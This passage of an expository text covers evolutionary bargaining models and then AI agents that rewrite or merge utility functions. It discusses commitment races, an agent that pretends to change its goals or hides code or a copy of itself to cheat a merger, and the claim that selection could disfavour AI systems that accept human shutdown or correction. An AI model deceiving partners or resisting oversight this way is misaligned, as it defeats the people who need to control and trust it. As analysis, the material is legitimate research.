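Selection led to an equal split in about 62 per cent of runs, and most of the others ended close to it. The average payoff across all runs was about 4.5 dimes out of a possible 5. O'Connor (2022) explains in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that more populations reach the equal split because it is the only state in which the demands of any two agents who meet add up to exactly the whole stock.

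These frequencies assume that every starting mixture is equally likely. In the game with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, suppose almost all agents are greedy and a few are fair or modest. The modest agents earn 2.5, while the fair ones earn almost nothing because nearly everyone they meet is greedy. The modest agents multiply, and the population ends up in the wasteful mixture. A population with a history of fighting for everything is therefore less likely to become fair than the simulated populations were.

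Relatedness makes fairness more likely, because fair agents do better with their own kind than greedy or modest agents do. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) confirms Skyrms's finding that the mixture of greedy and modest agents almost disappears once relatedness reaches 0.2. In the game above, a rare fair type can invade the mixture if relatedness exceeds 1/6. At relatedness r, the modest share of the mixture rises to 1/(3(1 − r)), because greedy agents meet each other more often than they would without relatedness. A fair mutant then earns 5r + 5/3, which exceeds the 2.5 earned by agents in the mixture when r is above 1/6.

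D'Arms and colleagues question whether agents would tend to meet their own kind, and they built a model in which agents can also be less likely to do so. Their doubt is reasonable if agents can choose whom to deal with, because a greedy agent gains nothing from meeting another greedy agent and so has a reason to look for a modest one.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms also placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each bargained with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better. The equal split took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator equation. The exceptions all started with fewer than 17 fair agents. When the agents had random partners each generation instead of fixed neighbours, the equal split won in only about 70 per cent of runs. Changing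 the copying rule made little difference.

Fairness spreads from the edges of a group of fair agents. An agent just behind the edge meets only fair neighbours and earns 5 from each, or 40 in total. A greedy agent at the edge that demands 6 earns at most 30, because at best it gets 6 from each of five neighbours who demand 4 and nothing from three who are fair. A fair agent directly opposite earns 35, because only one of its eight neighbours is greedy. The greedy agent therefore has a higher-earning fair neighbour to copy, while fair agents at the edge have no reason to change their demand.

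This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that local competition favours spite, but the two cases differ in whom agents can see. The fair agents behind the edge never deal with greedy agents, who therefore cannot lower their payoffs, and their fair neighbours can see how well they do. They play the same role as the other markets in the experiments of Apesteguia and colleagues, where firms competed less fiercely if they could see results from outside their own market.

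### The long run

The economist Peyton Young asked what happens if agents occasionally try a different demand at random. In the mixture of demands for 4 and 6 dimes, enough agents might try 5 at the same time to tip the population into the equal split. The reverse can happen too, but it is much less likely. As Alexander and Skyrms explain, Young showed that as these random demands become rarer, the proportion of time the population spends at the equal split approaches one.

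Young's result can take a very long time to apply. In a population of 10,000 with demands of 4 and 6, at least 1,334 of the 3,333 greedy agents would have to switch to 5 in the same round. If each experiments 1 per cent of the time, only about 33 of them experiment in a typical round.

The result also depends on both sides being alike. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) describes Young's model of two separate populations, such as landlords and tenants, in which agents respond to a sample of past bargains. The long-run division is a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The weights depend on how many past bargains each side can observe, so selection still favours agreement, but on terms that benefit the better-informed side. If agents value each unit equally, a side that sees twice as many bargains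 as the other gets two thirds of the stock.

Visible labels can also lead to unequal agreements. O'Connor describes populations with two groups, say green and yellow, in which agents can make different demands of each group and learn only from their own group. Greens might always demand 7.5 from yellows, who always demand 2.5 from greens. No stock goes to waste, and a yellow agent that demanded 5 would get nothing, so the convention is stable. Simulated groups often reach an equal split, but they also regularly reach unequal ones.

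The label settles who gives way, as ownership did for Bourgeois agents. But an agent can be an owner in one contest and an intruder in the next, while its colour stays the same. When the groups are the same size and members of the same group split equally, greens earn 6.25 on average and yellows 3.75. If the two groups also compete for shares of one population, the yellow group shrinks and may die out, even though its members reach agreements.

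### The advantage of being stubborn

The agents so far have made their demands without knowing whom they face. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) lets agents recognise each other's strategies. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone, while responsive agents take whatever an obstinate agent leaves and split equally with each other.

Responsive agents never cause a fight, but in a population of them, an obstinate mutant that demands 7.5 units gets it every time, while the others earn 5. If g is the share of such mutants, they earn 7.5(1 − g) on average and responsive agents earn 5 − 2.5g. The two are equal when half of the population is obstinate, and everyone then earns 3.75. A mutant that demands all 10 units earns 5 in this mixture. As demands rise, responsive agents earn less. Once they have gone, only agents that demand everything are left, and they get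 nothing from each other.

Obstinate agents that demand exactly half can prevent this. They earn 5 from each other and from responsive agents, and leave a greedy agent with nothing. If f is their share of the population and everyone else is responsive, a mutant that demands all 10 units earns 10(1 − f) on average, which is less than 5 if f is more than one half. Ellingsen found that the only neutrally stable populations have a majority that insists on half and a minority that adapts. Selection favours tough bargainers here, but the result is equal splits.

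The arrangement has the same weakness as the populations of retaliators and tit-for-tat players described earlier. As long as nobody is greedy, fair obstinate agents and responsive agents earn the same, so their shares of the population can drift. When a greedy mutant appears, the responsive agents do better, because they get 2.5 from it while the obstinate ones get nothing. Each obstinate agent gives up that payoff to deter greed, which benefits everyone else.

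Dawid and Dermietzel simulated this process with 100 agents and a mutation rate of 1 per cent. An equal split emerged quickly and lasted when there were no responsive agents, but it broke down repeatedly when they were included. In one typical run, agents split equally for most of the first 23,000 periods, until a few mutants demanded everything. There were many responsive agents to exploit, so the mutants multiplied and wiped out both other types. Disagreement was common for almost 10,000 periods before the equal split returned.

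When agents rarely revised their strategies and all did so together, the equal split broke down more often if they looked at everyone's results for examples to copy than if they looked at only five others', but it recovered much faster. Agents that saw everyone's results earned an average of about 92 per cent of what equal splits would have given them, compared with about 59 per cent for those that saw only five.

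Uncertainty about the size of the stock also makes it less advantageous to insist on a fixed amount. Suppose the stock is equally likely to be 8 or 12 units, and agents see its size only after obstinate agents have fixed their demands. Two agents that each insist on 5 clash and get nothing when the stock is 8, so they average 2.5 each. A responsive agent facing one of them takes what is left, either 3 or 7, and averages 5, so responsive agents spread. Greedy agents that insist on 7 can then spread too, because that demand always succeeds against responsive agents. Ellingsen found that in sufficiently noisy environments, greedy and responsive agents coexist and some conflict remains.

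### Why some stubborn agents persist

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining over time in which each side may be an irrational type that never changes its demand. A rational agent can imitate such a type in the hope that its opponent will give in. If both do this, they waste time before they agree. The delay disappears as irrational types become very rare, provided that many kinds of them are possible. The more patient side then gets the larger share, in proportion to its patience, so an agent that discounts the future at half the rate of its opponent gets two thirds. Selection may therefore favour patience for a second reason, besides the advantage of saving resources for later.

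Abreu and Gul take the irrational types as given. In *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2001) ask whether such types would survive selection if rational agents' more sophisticated behaviour slightly reduced their payoffs. They prove that a stable population must contain some stubborn agents, however small this reduction is. As with the complexity costs discussed earlier, an agent that insisted on half would get the same share as the others in a population of rational agents that always split equally, but without the reduction.

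In Abreu and Sethi's stable populations, stubbornness can lead to anything from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire stock. Stubborn agents are most common at the two extremes, where they waste either almost nothing or almost everything. The waste depends more on what they demand than on how many of them there are. An agent that could rewrite itself might choose to become stubborn.

### Inequity aversion and learning

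An agent may also be tough because it dislikes unequal outcomes. Torsell (2026), in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, studied whether such agents can displace selfish ones in the demand game with 10 units and demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. A selfish agent's utility is its own payoff. A fairminded agent subtracts a penalty for inequality:

utility = own payoff − α × (difference between the two payoffs).

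In the main version α is 0.25, so a fairminded agent that gets 2.5 while its partner gets 7.5 has a utility of 1.25. If the shares are reversed, its utility is 6.25, because it also dislikes inequality in its own favour.

Agents play 50 rounds with the same partner, whose type they do not know. Each begins with random beliefs about what its partner will demand and updates them by counting the partner's past demands. In every round, it makes the demand with the highest expected utility. The total payoff over the 50 rounds, without the penalty for inequality, then determines how fast each type multiplies. Torsell's simulations gave these average totals for the agent on the left:

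| | against selfish | against fairminded |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fairminded | 236 | 234 |

Fairminded agents do better than selfish ones against either type of partner. They therefore take over from any starting share, however small, under the replicator equation or any other process in which the more successful type grows faster. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 agents each. Fairminded agents took over in 990 of them, and the other 10 had all started with very few fairminded agents.

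Fairminded pairs have an advantage partly because they learn to agree faster. Demanding half is their best choice under most beliefs, so they reach a stable agreement after about 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for two selfish agents, and waste less of the stock on failed bargains.

When a fairminded agent meets a selfish one, they usually split equally too. But the fairminded agent gets 7.5 in 7.2 per cent of cases, and the selfish agent gets it in only 2.1 per cent. The fairminded agent is less willing to accept a small share. If each is sure that its partner will demand either 5 or 7.5, the selfish agent settles for 2.5 once it thinks the chance of 7.5 is above 50 per cent, while the fairminded agent does so only above about 71 per cent. The fairminded agent's dislike of inequality works like the stubbornness in Ellingsen's model and sometimes gets it the larger share.

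Earlier models suggested that selfishness is stable when agents cannot see each other's preferences. Torsell's agents can't see them either, but over 50 rounds they learn from each other's behaviour, which reflects those preferences. When a fair-minded agent refuses to accept 2.5, its partner's expectations change, so the agent's preferences can influence its partner without being visible.

The selfish agents in this model are also short-sighted. They choose the best demand for the current round and cannot plan to influence what their partner learns. A selfish agent with more foresight could hold out for half, or for more than half, whenever this left it better off in the long run.

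Torsell acknowledges that the population contains only two types and that the agents play only one kind of game. Fairmindedness might be a disadvantage in other games, and other preferences might beat it in this one. The result also depends on which demands the agents can make. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, the fairminded type's advantage almost vanished.

One important missing rival is an agent that always demands 7.5. With Torsell's settings, a selfish partner would take about 31 rounds on average to learn to give in to it. Over 50 rounds, the stubborn agent would earn less than 190, so it could not invade a selfish population. Over 100 rounds, it could invade, because it would earn about 510, compared with 500 from splitting equally every time. A fairminded partner with α = 0.25 would hold out for about 80 rounds, so always demanding 7.5 would earn more than equal splitting only in relationships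 of more than about 240 rounds. With α at 0.5 or above, the partner would never give in, because it would accept 2.5 only if it were completely certain that the other would demand 7.5. Longer relationships therefore make stubborn demands more profitable against agents that can learn to give in, and mild fairmindedness only increases the number of rounds this takes.

### Dealing with rival ideas of fairness

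Insisting on a fair share works well if everyone agrees on what is fair, but two stubborn agents who honestly disagree may end up with nothing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid this in a forum post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma of four rounds between agents that can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect. Suppose one agent offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give it 14 and the other 9. The other would gain by accepting, since it would get only 8 if they both always defected. But an agent known to accept such offers will never get a better one, so he thinks it should refuse.

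Suppose the other side sincerely believes that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair, while you believe in 12 each. Accepting 11 and 13 would reward it for its view of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that you could instead accept, say, 10 for you and 11 for the other side. Both of you get more than 8, but the other side gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you, so it gains nothing by exaggerating what it considers fair. The general rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than you think is fair for it.

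In practice, each agent would list deals, starting with the one it considers fair and getting gradually worse for both sides. The two would settle on a deal that appears on both lists. If their views of fairness were too far apart, each would get what it would have had without an agreement.

A commenter named Stuart suggested a less wasteful version, in which each side receives what the other considers its fair share. In the example, you would get 11 and the other side 12, instead of 10 and 11. But the other side could then exaggerate its claim without losing anything, because its payoff depends only on your view of fairness. Another commenter objected that it could lower your payoff on a whim or out of slight spite, and that even a tiny penalty would prevent this.

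The rule also applies to the demand game if agents see a demand before they respond to it. Suppose an agent splits equally with any willing partner but accepts a demand for 7.5 only 64 per cent of the time. A greedy partner then gets 4.8 on average, slightly less than the 5 from an equal split, and the agent gets 1.6 on average instead of nothing. Such an agent can invade the mixture of one third modest and two thirds greedy agents that kept out the simple fair mutant. It averages 5 against the modest agents and 1.6 against the greedy ones, or about 2.73 overall, compared with 2.5 for the residents.

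This leniency is a disadvantage in small populations. A greedy agent earns 4.8 from the lenient one, which is left with 1.6, and in a population of fewer than 18 this difference puts a greedy mutant ahead of the residents. The penalty also fails if a greedy agent can make the same deal again with someone else. Yudkowsky notes that a buyer offered half as many goods at an unfairly low price loses nothing if the seller next door makes the same offer.

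The post acknowledges that the proposal does not define a fair division. Utility functions have no common scale, so "12 each" has no clear meaning for two agents that want different things. In evolutionary models, fitness provides a common scale, but agents need not care about fitness.

The rule also does not remove the problem of agents that give in to everyone. When a greedy agent appears, agents that always give in get 2.5 from it while the lenient agents get 1.6, so the share that always give in tends to grow. Once they exceed about 7 per cent of the population, a greedy agent earns more than 5 on average and can spread. Agents that refused every demand for 7.5 could keep greedy agents out even if almost two thirds of the population gave in. Yudkowsky argues in the comments that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents do not make it worthwhile for everyone else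 to demand more.

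## Agents that rewrite or merge their utility functions

An agent whose preferences put it at a disadvantage in bargaining could, in principle, change them. Animals depend on mutation and selection to alter their preferences, but an AI system with access to its own code might rewrite its preferences directly.

### Why agents protect their goals

An agent normally protects its goal, because it judges any change to that goal by its current one. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It would resist a change that made it want to play checkers too, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that a mistaken change could affect everything the agent does from then on. An agent that loves books and lets an arsonist alter its goals might spend the rest of its existence burning them.

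Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will protect their utility functions from change. Two are unlikely to matter much. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, or it might save storage by deleting a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent gives itself a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even at its own expense, and shows this desire to possible attackers. If they believe it, they leave the agent alone, which helps it pursue its original goal.

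An agent may also accept a change to its utility function because the alternative is worse. A very poor system might take payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed.

### When a visible change pays

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) build on Shulman's exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. They accept "weak" orthogonality, which holds that for almost any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment where it is possible. They reject "strong" orthogonality, which holds that almost any combination is possible in every environment, arguing that in some environments an agent intelligent enough to understand its situation would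 change its goal.

They expect an agent to do this mainly when three conditions hold:

- It expects the change to serve its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can see at least part of its utility function.

An AI system that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would not meet the second condition, so it would probably keep its goal.

The first condition can be met when other agents respond to the agent's goal itself. If they responded only to its actions, the agent could act differently and keep the goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless you really change what you want.

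A more ordinary use of rewriting a utility function is to make promises or threats believable. Suppose an AI system gains 10 utility if Alice helps it, and it promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 4. Once she has helped, it gains nothing by giving the reward, so she expects it to break the promise and doesn't help. If the system visibly rewrites its utility function to subtract 5 for breaking the promise, it will keep the promise. Alice then helps, and the system gains 6 by its original utility function instead of nothing.

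A reputation for honesty can also make promises believable, but it works less well for a system that can rewrite itself. If the system cheats another agent, it can later rewrite itself to win back trust, so it has less to lose by cheating. And if everyone knows that it could rewrite itself to keep its promises, its failure to do so suggests that it plans to cheat.

Complete honesty can be a disadvantage, though. In another of their examples, an AI system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. A system that cannot lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever this was true, so the attacker could infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If the system loses 10 when its castle is destroyed and 2 when its fields are raided, an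 honest system loses 5 on average, while a known liar is always raided and loses 2.

Rewriting its utility function can also make an agent a tougher bargainer. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, and one has visibly modified itself so that getting less than $80 would be terrible for it. The other will probably accept $20, because the alternative is nothing. But two agents with this modification can't agree on a split, so both get nothing. If unmodified agents split equally with each other, and the tough type spreads by copying, the two types do equally well once 60 per cent of the population is tough. Agents of both types then average $32, instead of the $50 they would get if none were tough.

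An agent could protect itself against blackmail in a similar way, by making itself hate giving in. It would then have to define blackmail. A partner who insists on $80 might count as a blackmailer, but one who insists on $50 probably shouldn't. Neither should a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

### Competition that uses up the original goal

Miller and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that extreme competition could make agents give up almost everything they originally wanted. Let p be the share of an agent's utility function that it devotes to influencing other agents, for example by making itself trustworthy or dangerous to attack. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes to its original goals. The argument has these steps:

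- Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An agent that is even slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All agents have the same technology, so none has an advantage that would let it relax.
- The agents do not coordinate to reduce the competition.
- Agents meet in random pairs every day, and can reliably cooperate only if their utility functions show that they will.
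- An agent with a higher p gets more resources from these meetings.
- Whatever p the others have chosen, an agent does better with slightly more, so p approaches one.

They compare this to a famine in which Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, offers to save the 70 per cent of people who injure themselves most. People would injure themselves more and more, until the survivors were hardly better off than the dead.

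Earlier claims about selection on final goals faced an objection based on strategy-stealing. A patient paperclip maximiser can behave just like an agent that wants only to survive, so selection favours neither. The argument here avoids that objection because, if other agents can see the maximiser's goals, they can treat it differently even though it behaves the same.

The claim that a higher p always brings more resources is doubtful. Suppose an agent puts weight 1 − p on its own payoff and weight p on keeping agreements, and counts breaking one as a loss of 10. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, cheating a cooperator gains 2. The agent keeps its word if 10p is at least 2(1 − p), so p must be at least one sixth. Raising p further would not change the agent's behaviour, so its partners would have no reason to reward the increase. Larger temptations require a higher p, but p would approach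 one only if the temptations had no limit, or if partners rewarded the weight for its own sake.

The argument depends even more on the assumption that agents do not coordinate. They would all be better off if they agreed on a maximum p and kept part of their original goals. Miller and colleagues describe this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and do not know whether the agents could escape it. The argument already assumes that agents can see one another's utility functions, which should also help them notice when one breaks the agreement. But a paperclip maximiser could promise to keep at least half of its weight on paperclips, then go below half in a way visible to only one useful neighbour.

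Even without an agreement, an agent that chooses its own changes has a reason to stop short of p = 1. A paperclip maximiser would accept a 1 per cent weight on paperclips if it would otherwise die, but it gains nothing by surviving with no interest in paperclips. Miller and colleagues therefore expect the weight on the original goal would probably not fall to zero. However, if keeping the last 1 per cent still reduced an agent's chances of survival, agents that kept it would lose to any that had dropped it by accident.

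The survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function, but this wouldn't necessarily make them friendly. Agents that each want their own survival have goals that are alike only in form, so they remain rivals.

Miller and colleagues also give an example in which the agents do not converge. If a utility function can be either aggressive or passive, and two aggressive agents waste a lot of resources fighting, the population settles into a mixture of the two types, as in the Hawk-Dove game, and no single utility function is best.

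### Foresight instead of random variation

Mutants arise whether or not they are useful, and selection then determines which ones spread. An agent that rewrites itself can compare possible changes before making one, which alters some of the earlier results.

Agents with foresight can make changes together that would fail if one agent made them alone. In the earlier game about deals, selection removed a lone deal-maker, but two agents that understood the game could agree to become deal-makers at the same time and earn 2 each.

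Foresight can also protect defences that nobody is currently testing. Omohundro observes that evolution and markets only put pressure on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, whereas a self-improving system would consider every possible weakness. Populations of retaliators and tit-for-tat players broke down because agents that never hit back could spread by chance while there was nobody to exploit them. An agent with foresight would not give up retaliation just because it hadn't needed to retaliate lately. It might still leave retaliation to others if retaliating lowered its own payoff and a general fear of retaliation protected everyone.

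Fishers with foresight still choose the kind of spite that selection produced in the fishery. If two selfish fishers choose their visible weights on each other's fitness at the same time, each one's best choice is −0.2 when the other chooses −0.2. Each earns 15.6, the same as under selection.

Finally, selection favours changes that help an agent multiply, even if the agent would reject them because they don't serve its present goal. A paperclip maximiser could refuse a change that would double the number of its descendants if those descendants would not make paperclips. Selection would then favour agents that accept such changes, as it favours agents content with any powerful successor.

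### The race to commit first

An agent that can see its opponent's commitments will often give in to them. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, selfish agents retreated from visibly committed hawks and left them the whole prize. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit first, and if both commit before learning about each other, they fight.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to believable threats. An agent comes first, though not necessarily in clock time, if it commits before learning of the other's commitment and the other learns of its commitment while still free to choose. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully.

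*The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could hope to get. When the two systems meet many years later, they go to war.

These two standards of fairness can differ a good deal. Suppose A and B divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every unit equally, while B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, their demands add up to more than the 100 units available.

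Kokotajlo argues that intelligence might not prevent this problem, because the pressure to commit early could make even intelligent agents commit before they understood the situation. In response to the objection that humans rarely carry out ruinous threats, he argues that AI systems could make extreme commitments simply by altering their code, and could make those commitments easier to believe. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

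Several remedies could reduce the damage:

- **Commit without looking.** *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could escape its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The remaining claim was that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.
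- **Leave room for disagreement about fairness.** Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent accepts less than its fair share if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair for it. In the example above, A could get 49 and B could get 33, which wastes 18 units instead of all 100.
- **Refuse to reward early commitments.** If an agent never gives in to anyone who committed early in order to exploit it, its rivals gain nothing by racing. But the refusal is a commitment too, and it deters only rivals that learn about it in time.

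### Merging two agents into one

Two agents could also avoid conflict by merging into one. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Dai (2008) starts from the choice two companies face when they want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but the new company has to make sure that its employees and managers serve its interests instead of their own.

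AI systems might avoid this second problem by building a new system that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new system only while building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than proving what code an existing system is running. If so, a whole society of AI systems might merge into one. Agents that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that everyone did so. Dai notes that this might stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party to check them.

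Agents would still have to bargain over the weights, and there may be no weights that make the merged system prefer an even split between their goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a stapler maximiser merge and own 100 units of metal, each of which makes one paperclip or one stapler. With a weight of 51 per cent on paperclips and 49 per cent on staplers, the new system makes 100 paperclips and no staplers. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all the ways of using up the metal, including an even split.

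The founders could write the split into the agent's instructions, or toss a coin to decide which goal it will serve. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests slightly adjusting the utility functions so that the best compromise is no longer all or nothing. In this example, each extra paperclip or stapler could count for a little less than the one before.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that AI systems that merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on those laws to protect their property. It also concludes that a system that lets humans shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that does not. If merging is a competitive advantage, selection could therefore work against systems that remain under human control.

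### Weights that follow beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi showed that a merged system with fixed weights is efficient if its founders have the same beliefs. Critch proved that this is generally not true when their beliefs differ. An efficient system must then use each founder's own beliefs to judge what is good for that founder, and must give more weight over time to the founder whose beliefs better predict what the system observes.

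*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20, but if Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

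No robot with fixed weights can do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is higher, she always gets everything. Dai originally proposed averaging the founders' beliefs as well as their utility functions. With equal weights, this would also give Alice and Bob only 20 each.

Let wᵢ be a founder's starting weight and Pᵢ the probability that the founder gave in advance to what the system has observed. The new weight is

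wᵢPᵢ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and the robot gives her the whole cake. Small differences in accuracy compound over many observations. If Alice assigns a probability of 60 per cent to each of 20 observations and Bob assigns 50 per cent, her weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.97.

The same formula describes how each type's share of a population changes when types multiply in proportion to their fitness, except that accurate prediction takes the place of fitness. Merging can therefore end the competition between two agents, but one agent's goal can still gain influence over the new system while the other's loses it. The goal that gains influence is the one whose original agent had more accurate beliefs, whatever the goal is.

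MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, presented his result as a possible way for rival AI developers to share a system instead of racing. But an efficient deal may not be acceptable to everyone. A system that serves only Alice is efficient, but Bob would reject it if he could do better alone. Critch adds that founders could exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or misreport their beliefs. The result also assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought that Bob had seen something she had not, she might prefer to trade some of her weight for the information.

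The founder whose beliefs turn out to be wrong may also regret the deal. Critch and Russell note that it works only if both sides uphold it after the bets are settled.

### Cheating on a merger

An agent does best when others wrongly believe it has changed its goals. Suppose two fishers agree to care equally about each other's fitness, but one only pretends to. The honest fisher puts in an effort of 3.33, and the pretender responds with 4.17. The pretender earns about 17.4 and the honest fisher about 15.3, which is less than the 15.6 that each would earn without the agreement.

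An agent could also actually change its goals but hide a program that later changes them back. Miller and colleagues point out that the changed agent would want to keep its new goals, so it would search its own code for such programs. The search uses resources, and partners who fear it will miss one have less reason to trust the agent.

Even an agent that changes its utility function honestly can end up with a bad result by its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful system that aims for more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their merged utility function, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating could outweigh the loss of every paperclip, in which case the former paperclip maximiser would agree to minimise paperclips. It could have protected itself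 by ruling out any later change that conflicted with its original goal, but its partners might then have trusted it less.

Building a new system together avoids some of these problems, as long as neither builder can sabotage it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a discouraging example from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent to expert judges. The scenario for the 2015 contest was two countries inspecting each other's nuclear weapons before dismantling them. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data the detector analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon and a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

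Assadi is also unconvinced that advanced AI systems will be able to coordinate almost perfectly. If they resemble today's neural networks, inspecting their code may reveal little more about their goals than inspecting our brains reveals about ours. Systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, since this would help them find partners, but technology could also make deception easier.

Agents could limit the gains from cheating by handing over their resources in small steps, so that a cheat could take only one instalment. This doesn't help if an agent can hide a copy of itself before the merger. The original would hand over everything as promised, but the copy would benefit from the peace without having given up anything.

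### Would selection come to an end?

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win conflicts over territory.

Assadi argues that preventing an evolutionary future would require a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or such a large advantage for defenders that they could ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, it is at least as likely as all three failing to appear. Someone who gives each an even chance, assuming that the others have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more, leaving aside human extinction and an AI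 takeover.

Agents that merge their utility functions could form a single government or coordinate strongly. AI systems could also build what Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman call "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further help from the parties to it.

Exact copying of goals would not end selection. AI systems might preserve their goals for a very long time, because they can correct copying errors, need not die of old age and can return to an earlier version if their goals drift. This would stop new goals from appearing by accident. But if two lineages with different goals grew at different rates, the faster one would still take over.

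Merging ends the rivalry between the founders' goals, but the merged system may still need to build copies and successors, and some of them could develop goals of their own. To end selection on goals, agents would probably need both a merger and reliable copying. The merger would make reliable copying more practical, because a system without rivals can use 1 per cent of its resources to check new designs without losing share to competitors.

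A merger that left two groups could be more dangerous than no merger, because selection on relative success favours spite most strongly when only two competitors remain. If relative size still decided which group survived, neither would gain from a deal that helped both equally.

Even a complete merger would not undo earlier selection. Assadi notes that competition may change what agents value before anyone can stop it. The weight each agent's utility function gets in a merger would also depend on how well that agent could do without merging. Agents that had gained power through earlier competition would get most of the influence, and weak agents might get almost none.

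## Experiments with language-model agents under selection

Researchers have begun to put populations of language models under selection. In most of these experiments, agents that do well pass on a prompt or a written strategy, while the underlying model stays the same.

If such a population becomes more cooperative, there are three possible causes:

- **Selection.** Cooperative strategies earned more, so more agents ended up with them.
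- **Drift from rewriting.** The model that writes each new agent's strategy tends to make it friendlier, whatever the old one earned. Unlike the random drift of the earlier sections, this kind has a direction.
- **Trained habit.** The model cooperated from the start because of what it learned from human text and later training.

### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment on selection among language-model agents. Twelve copies of one model started with 10 units each. In each round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see what the recipient had last given, and what the agent it gave to had given before that. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies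 before writing their own.

Each model had five runs of ten generations. On average, wealth rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Only three of the Claude runs succeeded. Agents in those runs gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. This would fit a threshold like the one tit-for-tat must reach to spread among defectors, but five runs are too few to establish it.

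All three causes may have contributed. Claude's agents were more generous than GPT-4o's from the start. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they could not rule out a bias in the rewriting.

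### A market with a control group

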